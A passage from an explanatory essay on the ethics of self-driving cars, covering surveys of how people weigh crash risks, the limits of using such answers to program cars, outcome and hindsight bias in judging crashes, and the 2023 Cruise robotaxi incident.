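Other studies suggest that perspective has a limited effect on judgments of self-driving cars. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, participants judged a choice between saving pedestrians and saving the people in the car, from the viewpoint of a pedestrian, an occupant or an observer. Their viewpoint affected their judgments of what a human driver should do, but their judgments of self-driving cars were much the same from all three. In every condition, they were more willing to accept a swerve that killed one person to save four than a swerve that killed one to save one.

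de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, gave participants more control by asking them to program their own cars. The car could save either its driver or five pedestrians, and four experiments examined how the risk of injury affected the decision. Most participants chose to save the pedestrians, but the risks they perceived made an important difference. A survey that says only who will die cannot pick up that difference.

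### Checking that people understand the question

Anyone who moves the yellow car away from the middle might be making a moral choice or might not have realised that the middle is safest. To guard against such misunderstanding, Krügel and Uhl asked two control questions before the task, and only those who answered both correctly could continue. Of 4,104 people, 1,807 (44%) passed.

Some of these participants later took part in a follow-up. In one task, 50 of 57 people picked the picture in which their own risk was lowest. At the end, 99 of the 108 people in the follow-up (92%) correctly answered that the risk was lowest in the middle. The main result is therefore unlikely to come from a misunderstanding. But the 92% applies only to people who had already passed the control questions, and most of the German public would apparently have failed at least one of those.

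Screening changes whose opinion the survey measures. The sample was representative by age, sex and region, but people who pass a comprehension test may reason differently from the rest. The survey offers some evidence of this. It included a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though 10 cents is the tempting answer, and 25% of participants got it right. When the yellow car was empty, those who solved the puzzle kept about three steps further from the fuller car than those who did not. Krügel and Uhl found no such difference when participants were passengers or when one neighbour was a cyclist, so the evidence is weak.

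A survey without any check would be worse, since confused answers add noise and can push the average towards the middle of the scale. A sensible compromise is to explain the task again to those who fail, let them answer, and report the results both with and without them. The exclusions matter only if the two sets of results differ, in which case the results without those who failed represent the opinion of less than half of the public.

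### Eight countries

The 2025 survey used the same kind of task on a much larger scale, again with a yellow car that was either empty or carrying a passenger. Krügel and Uhl report that in all eight countries, which had different cultural backgrounds, the vast majority of participants took the severity of an accident into account instead of only minimising its probability. The balance between the two hardly differed between countries. Krügel and Uhl also did not find the conflict between what people approve of for others and what they want for themselves, but the survey did not ask what people would buy, so the earlier doubt applies here too.

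The agreement is impressive given the regional differences in the Moral Machine, and Krügel and Uhl infer that global consensus will be easier to reach on distributing risk than on crashes. But part of the contrast may come from the questions, since the Moral Machine also asked about traits such as age, on which regions differed, whereas the slider task concerns only the type of vehicle and the number of people in each. People might disagree just as much about risk if the yellow car were passing a child on one side and a pensioner on the other.

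Countries can also have similar averages even when people within them disagree deeply. If half the people in one country want the car to stay in the middle and half want it to move 18 steps away from a car with five passengers, the average shift is nine steps, the same as in a country where everyone wants exactly nine. With a slider as imprecise as the one in the German survey, the two countries would be hard to tell apart from a single answer per person. Researchers could distinguish them by showing each participant the same scene several times, mixed in with others, and checking whether the same people kept choosing the middle.

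## Deciding how much weight survey answers can bear

The driving surveys produce fairly orderly averages. Before a manufacturer programs a car to follow those averages, it needs to know whether the answers measure views about risk that people really hold, and whether such views should shape policy. These questions need separate answers, because people can firmly hold an unjust view and a questionnaire can fail to detect a reasonable one.

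### Testing the answers

An answer is good evidence of a view about risk if the person understood the question and would have answered differently had the risk been much larger or smaller. They should give the same answer when a researcher rewords the question or repeats it a month later, and their behaviour should broadly fit what they say. For cars, the view must also carry over to the tiny or unknown probabilities of ordinary traffic. Three of the main surveys compare as follows:

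| Test | Brake or swerve (Meder and colleagues) | Five people or one (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) | Slider (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Sensible answers in the easy case | Sensible answers in the easy case | 44% passed the control questions |
| Scope sensitivity | Answers changed between 20% and 80% | Answers changed with relative risk | Answers changed with the number of passengers |
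| Other wording | "Never swerve" drew different answers | Trolley and car gave similar answers | Left and right gave different answers |
| Same people, weeks later | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Behaviour | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Real traffic | Lowest risk was 20% | Lowest risk was 0.2% | "Very small", with no number |

The Moral Machine and the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues never faced the tests about probability, because every death in them was certain.

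Trouble with percentages probably does not explain why so many people failed the slider's control questions. Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) asked two questions about proportions and percentages in a driving survey for *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, and had to exclude only 12 of 251 people. Their participants were young and averaged almost 17 years of education, so the public might do worse. But someone can be comfortable with percentages and still not see that the middle of the road is the safest place for the car.

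Researchers could check whether people who keep the yellow car away from a full vehicle also leave more room for a bus when they drive. If they do not, their answers would still have some value, since someone who speeds may sincerely think that cars should not speed. This check matters most when a company uses a survey to predict what people will buy or how much they will pay.

### Surveys that put a price on safety

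Economists have studied scope sensitivity for decades because governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. In *contingent valuation*, researchers ask people what they would pay for something with no market price, such as a slightly lower risk of dying. They convert the answers into a *value of a statistical life*. If 10,000 people would each pay \$580 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay \$5.8 million to prevent one expected death.

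The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommended that figure in draft guidelines in the late 1990s, according to a workshop talk in *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children’s Health Issues* (Hsu, 1999). The figure came from 26 studies, most of them about accidents at work and the rest contingent valuation surveys. Their estimates ranged from \$700,000 to \$16.3 million.

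For risks this small, the amount people will pay should be nearly proportional to the reduction in risk. Someone who would pay \$100 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk should pay about \$50 to remove half of it, because each half saves the same amount of risk and neither sum makes them much poorer. If they say \$100 both times, their first answer implies that the value of a statistical life is \$1 million, and their second implies \$2 million. The researcher could then get either figure by choosing how large a reduction to ask about.

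Beattie, Covey and colleagues (1998), in *On the contingent valuation of safety and the safety of contingent valuation*, tried hard to avoid this. In two studies, people discussed safety in focus groups before individual interviews, and they could revise their answers in light of the overall pattern. The answers still showed "extensive and persistent insensitivity" to the size of the safety improvement and also changed with how the researchers framed the question. The researchers concluded that values estimated in the conventional way were open to serious doubt.

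James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed the field in 1999 and found that most earlier surveys could barely have detected the problem. In an *internal* scope test, the same person answers questions about two sizes of risk reduction. In an *external* test, different people answer about each size, so no one can adjust a second answer to look consistent with the first. In Hammitt and Graham's own telephone surveys, the amounts people offered rose by less than the risk reduction did. They also compared an annual risk of 20 in 100,000 to 105 minutes in a year, but people who heard this analogy were no more sensitive to the size of the reduction than people who did not.

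Pictures worked better. A working paper by Phaedra Corso, Hammitt and Graham in Hsu's volume describes an earlier experiment in which John Loomis and Pierre duVair showed people either a risk ladder, which places a risk among more familiar ones, or a pie chart. Both groups' answers depended on whether the risk reduction was 25%, 50% or 75%, although the evidence was weaker for the ladder.

Corso, Hammitt and Graham then ran an external test with 1,104 people across the United States. They asked how much people would pay for a side-impact air bag that would lower their annual risk of dying in a crash to 1.5 in 10,000. The risk started at 2.5 in 10,000 for some people and 2 in 10,000 for others, so the first group was offered twice the reduction. Some people had no visual aid, and the rest received a ladder with a linear scale, a ladder with a logarithmic scale, or a large sheet printed with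 25,000 dots. In the version published in 2001, the amounts people would pay were roughly proportional to the reduction among those who had the dots, but not among those who had no visual aid.

Visual aids do not always have that much effect. Alan Krupnick and colleagues used pictures and sound to explain risk to 930 people in Hamilton, Ontario, and found that respondents would pay only about 1.6 times as much for a risk reduction five times as large.

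Another remedy avoids tiny probabilities. In 1999, Trevor Carthy and colleagues asked people what they would pay to avoid a non-fatal injury, and separately what risk of death they would accept from a treatment that would otherwise cure it. If someone would pay \$10,000 to avoid the injury and accept a 1% risk of death from the treatment, death is about 100 times as bad as the injury, which puts the value of preventing one death at \$1 million. These questions are easier to answer than questions about tiny probabilities. But the researchers assume proportionality when they multiply the two answers, so the method cannot show that people value small risks in proportion to their size.

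Part of this problem doesn't apply to the driving surveys, because they mostly compare one risk to life with another, and an error that inflates both risks equally cancels out. The error would matter if the car had to trade a risk against a delay. It is also unclear how to draw risks as small as those of ordinary driving. A single dot on Corso's sheet shows a risk of one in 25,000, so showing one in ten million would take 400 sheets.

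### How much the wording changes

In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman gave 102 people nine dilemmas in which a self-driving car with faulty brakes must kill one of two people, who differed in age, sex or social status. Each dilemma also offered a third answer, in which the car ignored the difference by staying on course, choosing at random or alternating between the two kinds of victim.

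Participants chose the third answer 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating. All three rules ignore personal traits, so impartiality would have looked less popular in a survey that offered only alternation than in one that offered only staying on course.

The difference was larger when the choice was between a child and an elderly person. Only 41% chose an impartial rule, compared with 77% and 61% who chose the option of treating young and old "equally" in two studies by Bigman and Gray. The samples also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, competent researchers could give a regulator opposite answers about whether most people would ignore age. The deaths in these dilemmas were certain, but there is no obvious reason why adding probabilities would make people less sensitive to wording.

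### When distorted probabilities look like values

A clear and stable answer can still mislead a designer if people give small probabilities too much weight. In the 2022 survey by Krügel and Uhl, a 0.2% risk to five road workers meant the same number of expected deaths as a 1% risk to one.

Multiplying Tversky and Kahneman's decision weights by the number of deaths gives 0.067 for the five workers and 0.040 for the one. Someone with these weights would find the danger to the five about 1.7 times as bad, even if they counted every death equally. A designer who saw only that person's choice might conclude that they were especially averse to large accidents.

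More people would die if cars were programmed to copy this person's choice. This person would find the two options equally bad only if the chance of an accident with the five fell to about 0.09%. At that point, endangering the five would mean 0.0046 expected deaths, less than half as many as endangering the one.

Some evidence suggests that the distortion was not this strong. In the trolley version, the five faced a 20% chance of death and the one faced certain death. The decision weight for 20% is about 26%, which makes the danger to the five seem only 1.3 times as great as it was. If decision weights had driven the answers, people would have protected the five more often in the car version. The two versions gave virtually identical results, though the groups were small enough for chance to hide a moderate difference.

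Researchers could check for this error by telling people that 1,000 such encounters would lead to about ten deaths under either policy, then asking the question again. People who change their minds had probably misjudged the probabilities. Those who still want to protect the five may have a moral reason, and researchers should ask what it is.

### Why a percentage is not a weight

A planner that adds up several kinds of harm needs a weight for each one. The share of people who chose an option in a survey doesn't provide that weight, because it measures how many people agree rather than how much they care.

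Suppose a car must either endanger five people with a 1% chance of a fatal crash or one person with a 2% chance, and 70% of respondents would endanger the one. If they compare expected harm, those respondents must think that killing five is more than twice as bad as killing one, but the result would be 70% whether they think it is 2.1 times as bad or 50 times as bad. Raising the single person's risk to 3% would distinguish these views, because only the respondents who think it is 2.1 times as bad would switch to endangering the five.

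We can tell how much weight a person gives an outcome only from the level of risk at which they switch their answer. The share of people who choose an option at any one level depends partly on which level the researchers chose. Nearly everyone would rather a car scraped a fence than hit a dog, while people may divide evenly over a hard choice between human lives, but this doesn't mean the dog matters more than the people.

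### Whether public opinion should guide the car

Suppose, though, that the answers passed every test. In the best-known argument for using them, which Nyholm quotes, Awad and colleagues say that even if ethicists agreed on how cars should behave, "their work would be useless if citizens were to disagree" and refuse to use the cars. If self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers, refusing to use them will lead to more deaths, so manufacturers have a reason to respect public opinion even where it is mistaken.

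This argument depends on what people will buy and tolerate, and their moral judgement of an imagined crash may not predict that. It would also support a policy that quietly moved risk onto cyclists, as long as there were too few cyclists to affect sales.

Krügel argues that because citizens take part in traffic, they should have a say in which distributions of risk are acceptable. This argument does not depend on sales. He borrows Sven Ove Hansson's idea of a "technocratic fallacy", which is to assume that because engineers can calculate how much risk a car creates, they are also competent to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

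That seems right, but it only shows that engineers should not decide alone. In a town with 90 motorists and ten cyclists, the motorists could vote to shift risk onto the cyclists. The cyclists would then have the same complaint against the majority as they would have had against the engineers. Surveys of adults also leave out children, who are at risk whenever they cross a road.

According to Nyholm, John Harris objects to the whole approach because he thinks a society should settle matters of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation, not through gut reactions to cartoon-like scenes. Harris also objects to machines deciding who lives and dies. Defenders of the surveys can reply that legislators deliberate better when they know what the public thinks, and that a survey need not settle the matter. Harris's second objection has less force against surveys about everyday risk,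 because a car cannot pass a cyclist without exposing somebody to some danger.

Krügel summarises two further objections. Björn Lundgren warns that the preferences a survey collects may be ethically bad, for example racist. The natural reply is to set limits first, as German law does by excluding personal characteristics, and to consult the public only about the rest. I think this reply succeeds, but it means that something other than public opinion sets the limits. Mrinalini Kochupillai, Christoph Lütge and Franziska Poszler doubt that people's intuitions about artificial cases carry over to real situations. Better surveys could partly address this doubt, for instance by using realistic risks and repeating the questions.

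Nyholm gives three reasons not to use survey answers as premises in an ethical argument:

- *Most people have little experience of self-driving cars*, and their attitudes will probably change as they gain some. This is a good reason to repeat surveys. It applies less to questions about sharing risk, since everyone who has crossed a road knows what it is like to be near traffic.
- *People do not have to justify their answers.* Interviews with specialists in self-driving cars, in *All things equal*, show why that matters. Some would have the car hit one person instead of a group because this saves more lives. Others would do so because a group's movements are harder to predict, a reason that would disappear if prediction software improved. A survey would record the same answer from both.
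- *People's attitudes conflict.* Many want other people's cars to minimise harm and their own car to protect them. There is no logical contradiction in thinking a tax fair and hoping to avoid paying it, so these people may well have a consistent moral view. But Nyholm is right that nobody could defend the exemption to everyone else.

Johannes Himmelreich, whose proposal Nyholm also describes, would treat the matter as a political problem. People disagree too deeply about ethics to settle on one theory, so they should look for a policy they can all accept for their own reasons. An ordinary survey is not well suited to finding such a policy, because it records what each person prefers rather than what each could accept.

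### Choosing without knowing one's own position

One way to reduce self-interest is to ask people to choose before they know who they will be. In an experiment published in 2019, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman described a car that could save either its single passenger or nine pedestrians. Participants imagined they had an equal chance of being any of the ten. They would have a nine-in-ten chance of living if the law made the car swerve and a one-in-ten chance if the law made it stay on course. According to Bruno and colleagues, this exercise made people more likely to favour saving the nine.

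*Moral Decision Making* objects that Huang and colleagues invited selfishness by telling participants to answer "from a purely self-interested perspective". But Harsanyi's argument relies on self-interest in the same way. A more serious difficulty is that the equal chances are imaginary, since someone who never rides in a self-driving car already knows they will be outside it.

Bruno and colleagues offered 239 Italians three options for a crash involving one passenger and three pedestrians. The table gives each person's chance of survival, with the sum of those chances in the last column.

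| Option | Passenger | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Pedestrian 3 | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 2.00 |
| Save the most people | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 2.98 |
| Protect the worst-off | 42% | 38% | 38% | 90% | 2.08 |

Participants first saw only the percentages, then learned which one belonged to the passenger and which to each pedestrian, and finally learned which person they were.

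| What participants knew | Protect the passenger | Save the most people | Protect the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages only | 4% | 64% | 33% |
| Everyone's role except their own | 6% | 52% | 42% |
| They were the passenger | 28% | 28% | 44% |
| They were a pedestrian | 5% | 72% | 23% |

When respondents knew their own position, support for saving the most people was 72% among those who would survive under that option and 28% among those who would almost certainly die. But people don't always favour themselves. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes an earlier study in which most people who took the passenger's perspective still favoured sacrificing the passenger.

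It is harder to explain why so many people protected the worst-off before they knew their own position. With an equal chance of being any of the four, a participant had a 74.5% chance of surviving under the option that saved the most people and a 52% chance under the option that protected the worst-off. Some may have accepted the lower chance for the sake of fairness. Others may not have added up the percentages. Bruno and colleagues describe the expected value of protecting the worst-off as just below that of the best option, but it saves 0.9 fewer lives on average.

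The results were also unstable. In a follow-up with 76 people, Bruno and colleagues showed the scenarios in random order, so some participants imagined being a particular person before judging the scenarios without a known role. Support for saving the most people fell to 46% when participants saw only the percentages and to 38% when they also knew the roles. In both cases, more people now chose to protect the worst-off. The second sample came through social networks instead of a paid panel, so question order may not be the only cause of the change.

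*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* describes a proposal to have people choose general principles in this way instead of judging individual cases, partly because the public can examine a principle more easily than a large set of choices. In its experiments with an AI assistant, people who did not know their position were more likely to choose a principle that helped the worst-off. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, similar ignorance increased support for saving the most people. Not knowing one's position can therefore reduce a bias, but it does not settle whether a designer should minimise total deaths or the largest individual risk.

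### Discussion in groups

In a citizens' jury or a deliberative poll, organisers invite ordinary people to study balanced information, question experts and discuss the issue before they give their views. These methods come closer to what Harris and Himmelreich want. They bring out people's reasons, and they should help people understand the task, since anyone confused by the slider could ask what the red bars meant.

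However, the focus groups held by Beattie and colleagues showed that discussion does not cure poor scope sensitivity. A jury might need practice with counts and pictures as well as discussion.

Small groups also give imprecise estimates of quantities. Individual answers to the German slider survey had a standard deviation of about 19 steps. If answers in a jury of 30 varied as much, their average would have a standard error of about 3.5 steps, larger than the 2.2-step effect of an additional passenger. A large survey can estimate how far people want the car to move, while a jury is better suited to questions of principle, such as whether limiting individual risk should take priority over reducing total deaths.

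Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane suggested in 2021 how to combine public opinion with ethical theory. Researchers would collect the public's judgements, set aside those that reflect bias, and look for policies that fit both the remaining judgements and the main ethical theories. Deciding what counts as bias is the difficult part. For example, a wish to protect the worst-off even if that means losing 0.9 of a life could be a mistake about numbers or a defensible view about fairness. Researchers who discard such answers should have to explain why in public.

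### A driving policy trained on human judgements

Engineers could also train a car's software directly on people's judgements. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Ethical Decision Head* with 200 invented collision scenarios, keeping 40 for testing. The software could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Human raters compared pairs of manoeuvres and said which was more ethical. A *reward model* learned to give higher scores to the manoeuvres they preferred. The driving software learned to earn a high reward, 70% of which came from those scores.

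Mbrice and colleagues then compared the software's choices with labels from a written rulebook. The "utilitarian" label was the manoeuvre that hit the fewest pedestrians, and the "Kantian" label was always to stay on course. Software can learn to stay on course without using any information about the scene, so the team used the Kantian label only to check that the training worked.

The software chose the utilitarian manoeuvre in 42.5% of the test scenarios after training on human feedback, compared with a peak of 90.3% without it. Mbrice and colleagues concluded that the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the software had learned ethics as people practise it.

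The evidence is far too weak to support that conclusion. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two raters. Swerving left was the correct answer in half of the 200 scenarios, so software that always swerved left would have scored 50%. The trained software never swerved left, but it did swerve right. A human dislike of swerving should have affected both directions, which suggests that at least part of the failure came from the training. The two scores may not be comparable, because no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 90.3%.

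The reward model also gives more weight to preferences that raters share. It uses a standard formula in which the gap between two manoeuvres' scores depends on how often raters prefer one to the other. A preference in 80% of comparisons corresponds to a gap of about 1.4, and a preference in 99% to a gap of about 4.6. If two raters always agree about a trivial choice but disagree about a choice between lives, the scores will therefore be further apart for the trivial choice.

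For decisions under risk, the main problem is that the labels treated every pedestrian as a certain casualty. Each scenario had a fixed number of pedestrians in each direction, and the labels did not count passengers. Mbrice and colleagues also disabled braking, because they designed the system for cases in which braking could not prevent a collision. But braking can still make a collision less severe, as the crash in Tempe showed.

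Even if the software agreed perfectly with these labels, that would not show that it could choose sensibly between a 0.2% risk to five people and a 1% risk to one. An engineer who counted a shape with a 20% chance of being a person as 0.2 of a pedestrian would be assuming that people want the car to minimise expected harm. Whether they do is one of the things the human judgements were supposed to reveal. More raters would not solve this unless they judged scenarios with different probabilities and severities.

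### What survey answers can be used for

None of this evidence justifies using a survey to set a numerical weight for risks of one in ten million, to decide how much risk is acceptable, or to override a limit that protects individuals. It does support some more modest uses:

- *Showing that the public is likely to reject a rule.* Krügel and Uhl found in several surveys, with different tasks and in different countries, that most people do not want cars to consider only the probability of a collision. A manufacturer can rely on that without knowing the exact percentage.
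- *Finding problems that designers have overlooked.* Krügel, Uhl and Bryn Balcombe asked 1,138 people in the United States about what a car should do after a crash. Most wanted it to stop, call the police and record the accident, and most believed that self-driving cars could already do so, although many cannot reliably detect a collision. Participants also said that they would pay for the technology, but the amounts deserve the same caution as other stated prices for safety.
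- *Choosing between policies that are already lawful and defensible.* If two lane positions both respect a limit on individual risk, a clear public preference for giving the fuller vehicle more room is a fair reason to choose that position. Researchers should first confirm the preference with different wording and with the same people some weeks later.
- *Estimating how people trade probability against deaths, within the range tested.* This requires several levels of each, visual aids and an external scope test. An estimate based on risks between 0.2% and 1% applies to risks of about that size, and a designer who extends it to everyday driving is relying on an assumption that no driving survey has tested.

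## Judging the decision after the outcome is known

Designers and survey participants consider what a car should do before anyone knows the outcome. After a crash, investigators, courts and the public judge the car's choice knowing its result, although the car acted on estimates.

Suppose the car in the braking example brakes hard, the dark shape turns out to be an empty bag, and the motorist behind runs into the car and dies. In hindsight, braking led to a death and protected nobody. But by the car's estimates, braking meant 0.03 expected deaths, compared with 0.05 for swerving and 0.18 for holding course. Someone can think the car ought to have held its course, given the facts now known, and still accept that braking was the sensible choice.

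### Reconstructing the choice

To judge the choice fairly, an investigator has to rebuild it as it stood before the car acted:

- *What had the car detected, and when?* The log should show each object's label and predicted path from moment to moment.
- *What could it have detected?* No sensor sees through a parked van, but in Tempe, Uber's software threw away positions it had already recorded.
- *What probabilities did it assign?* The investigator can compare them with how often similar shapes had turned out to be people before the crash.
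- *What options did it have?* These include options from several seconds earlier, when the car could still have slowed down gently.
- *What policy led to the choice?* The same policy will govern the next car that meets a dark shape.

The motorist's death could then lead to any of three findings:

| Finding | What the investigator discovers | Expected deaths from braking | Expected deaths from swerving |
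|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome only | The motorist's risk was 1%, as the software estimated | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Bad estimate | The motorist was so close that the risk was 4%, but the software estimated 1% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Bad rule | The software estimated 4% correctly, but its rule ignored people behind the car | 0.06 | 0.05 |

If the investigator finds only a bad outcome, the manufacturer should leave the policy alone. Making the car hold its course for such shapes would raise the expected deaths per encounter from 0.03 to 0.18. The manufacturer should improve how the car measures the traffic behind it if the estimate was bad, and replace the rule if the rule was bad. A bad rule can produce the right action, since a car that ignored the motorist would still have been right to brake when the risk was 1%. The investigator therefore needs to examine the rule even when the car acted correctly.

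The death is some evidence of a fault. A death was four times as likely if the motorist's risk was 4% rather than 1%, so an investigator who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the risk was 4% should raise that to about 31%. Finding the bag is much weaker evidence, because the software had already estimated an 80% chance that the shape was a bag. Once the log shows how close the motorist was, the investigator can estimate the risk directly, and the death adds little evidence.

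### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

People tend to give outcomes more weight than this. *Outcome bias* means judging a decision by how it turned out, even when the outcome reveals nothing new about the decision. *Hindsight bias* means overestimating afterwards how predictable the outcome was. The two often occur together, but an experimenter can separate them by telling people the probabilities.

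In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and probably lengthen his life but killed 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, students rated the successful decision higher 44% of the time and the failed one higher 9% of the time. Seven of the eight students asked said that outcomes should not count, but those seven still showed outcome bias.

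Baron and Hershey also asked 40 people about gambles on a fair roulette wheel, because the students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the description revealed. With the wheel, there was nothing more to know. When a man turned down \$200 for an 80% chance of \$300, participants rated his decision an average of 7.5 on a scale from −30 to 30 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also gave lower ratings to people who took the sure \$200 if the gamble would have paid off.

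The bias was smaller in a later experiment, where 29 people read that the physician had no further information and did not perform the operation. Among those who said that outcomes should not affect the rating, good outcomes added only 2.9 points on the same 60-point scale. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people and again found the bias, so the finding does not depend on the original 20 students.

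In *Moral Hindsight*, Fleischhut, Meder and Gigerenzer (2017) did not give participants any probabilities. Each of 671 Americans read one of six dilemmas, such as whether a government may grow a genetically modified maize that could prevent famine but might damage ecosystems. Some participants did not know whether the side effect would occur, while others learned that it had or had not. The researchers told those who knew the outcome to estimate the probability of the side effect as if they did not know.

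| What participants knew | Judged the action impermissible | Average estimate of the side effect's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome unknown | 31% | 46% |
| Side effect occurred | 43% | 61% |
| Side effect did not occur | 19% | 29% |

Participants' probability estimates tended to shift with the outcome whatever reason they gave for their moral judgments, but the judgments themselves did so only among the 274 who said their main reason was a trade-off between costs and benefits. The other 397 gave reasons such as the size of the threat, and their judgments did not clearly shift. People who reason in terms of expected harm may therefore be more exposed to hindsight bias, because a distorted probability estimate directly affects their judgment. This is tentative, since participants chose their reason after making the judgment, and some may have picked one that fitted it.

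Part of the change in probability estimates may also be reasonable. Brian Hedden argued in *Hindsight Bias Is Not a Bias* (2019) that an event's occurrence can be evidence that the earlier information supported predicting it. But a 15-point increase after a single outcome seems large for people who received the same description as everyone else.

Knowing the outcome can also distort legal judgments. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczen, 2022) reports ten experiments with 2,043 people, in which harmful outcomes made harm seem more probable, which made people more likely to attribute negligence. A car's log helps because it contains an estimate made before the crash. But the participants in the roulette experiment knew the exact odds and still judged by the result, so showing a jury the log may not be enough. An investigating body could give some assessors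 a record that stops at the moment of braking, mixed with records of similar decisions that ended well.

### Braking, swerving and the double standard

Meder and colleagues' second experiment tested how outcomes affect judgments of self-driving cars. The 766 participants evaluated a car that had collided with another road user after either braking in its lane or swerving. Outcome and hindsight effects were weaker when the car had stayed in its lane.

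This gives manufacturers an incentive to make cars stay in lane even when swerving would reduce expected collisions, because manufacturers may expect more blame if a swerve goes wrong. A verdict that stays the same whatever the outcome can still be wrong. People who always excuse braking could overlook the fault when a car brakes far too hard in front of a lorry.

In *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023) compared judgments of self-driving cars and human drivers. In their first experiment, 360 participants judged either a human driver or a self-driving car that could not brake in time. The driver or car had either hit an obstacle, killing the person inside, or hit and killed one, two or five pedestrians. Each participant rated 24 scenes from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable). Ratings rose with the number of lives saved, but participants always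 considered the human's action more justifiable than the same action by the car.

Some of this difference may be justified, because a manufacturer has years to plan and a driver has only a moment. But in a second experiment, the gap narrowed when the researchers called the car "Alina" and described it as having a mind. Those changes don't affect how long engineers have to plan, so part of the gap looks like prejudice. The participants were mostly young women. Every death was certain once the car had acted, so the experiments show a double standard about known outcomes but not whether people also hold cars to a stricter standard when outcomes are only estimated.

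### Moral luck and compensation

Some philosophers think that outcomes can rightly affect how much blame a person deserves. Nautilus' *How Considering False Histories Changes Our Moral Judgments* (2017) gives the example of two equally drunk people who drive home on similar routes. One kills a pedestrian, and the other happens not to encounter anyone. The law punishes the first driver much more harshly, and people usually blame that driver more. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called this *moral luck* in the 1970s.

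The main objection is that people are responsible only for what they can control, and the drivers did not control who was crossing the road. Defenders of moral luck can reply that this principle would leave people responsible for almost nothing, since nobody fully controls their temperament or the situations they face either. They can also say that what each driver did includes the outcome, so the first has killed someone and the second has not.

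Experiments weaken the appeal to intuition. In 2019, Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery found that most people who compared a lucky and an unlucky agent side by side blamed them equally. When separate groups each judged one agent, they assigned different amounts of blame, apparently because they judged probability and negligence differently. Views about punishment depended more on the outcome than views about blame did. The blame results suggest that many people do not endorse moral luck on reflection, though they cannot prove that those people are right.

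There are practical reasons for tying punishment to harm. Baron and Hershey note that it is usually hard to discover what someone knew, so severe harm can be a clue to negligence, and that punishing according to harm may set a clearer precedent. These reasons are weaker for a car whose log shows the information it had. Luck also matters less for a manufacturer than for a driver. If its cars brake 1,000 times in situations like our example, about ten following motorists will die. The company can foresee roughly that number, so it deserves blame or credit for the policy regardless of which ten motorists die.

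Compensation is different because it is for a loss, and only some of the people at risk suffer one. The motorist's family needs support whether or not anybody made a mistake. If the manufacturer profits from a policy that endangers motorists, it seems unfair to make the unlucky ones bear the whole cost. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suggested that users of self-driving cars could share such costs through a tax or compulsory insurance.

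Payments that depend on outcomes can also encourage good decisions. If a manufacturer had to pay \$10 million for each death, its expected cost would be \$300,000 for braking, \$500,000 for swerving and \$1.8 million for holding course. The company would pay only when someone died, but its cheapest option would still be the one with the least expected harm. This works only if the company pays the same amount for every victim. If courts awarded less for the deaths of people with low incomes, the company would save money by shifting risk onto them.

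### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed the crash. It found that, before hitting the woman, the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both her and the other car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

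The serious errors came next. The robotaxi stopped, but its software classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging the woman about 20 feet. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three failures from Exponent's report: the software did not detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's location.

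The first collision may have been mainly a bad outcome rather than a bad decision, although an investigator should also ask whether the robotaxi could have slowed when the other car struck the woman. The dragging involved a bad estimate and probably a bad rule. Suppose staying put in a traffic lane carries a one-in-10,000 chance of serious injury, and moving is certain to injure anyone underneath. Pulling over is safer only if the car is more than 99.99% sure that nobody is there. Software that had just lost track of a pedestrian could not reasonably be that sure. A better rule would have kept the car still even with the mistaken label.

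Cruise's conduct afterwards was a separate decision. Fortune (2024) reports that the company initially told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, but did not disclose that it had dragged her. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise says that one of the department's reasons was the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting on the morning after the crash.

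Cruise also commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Koopman (2024), an engineer who analysed both reports, notes that much of the law firm's 109-page report is about who knew what and who told whom, and that the public version of Exponent's 86-page analysis is partly redacted. The technical findings are credible partly because they embarrassed Cruise, which paid for them, but outsiders cannot check all of them. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a \$500,000 fine. General Motors closed Cruise that December. The injured woman received a settlement of roughly \$10 million, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026).

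### The Waymo collision in Santa Monica

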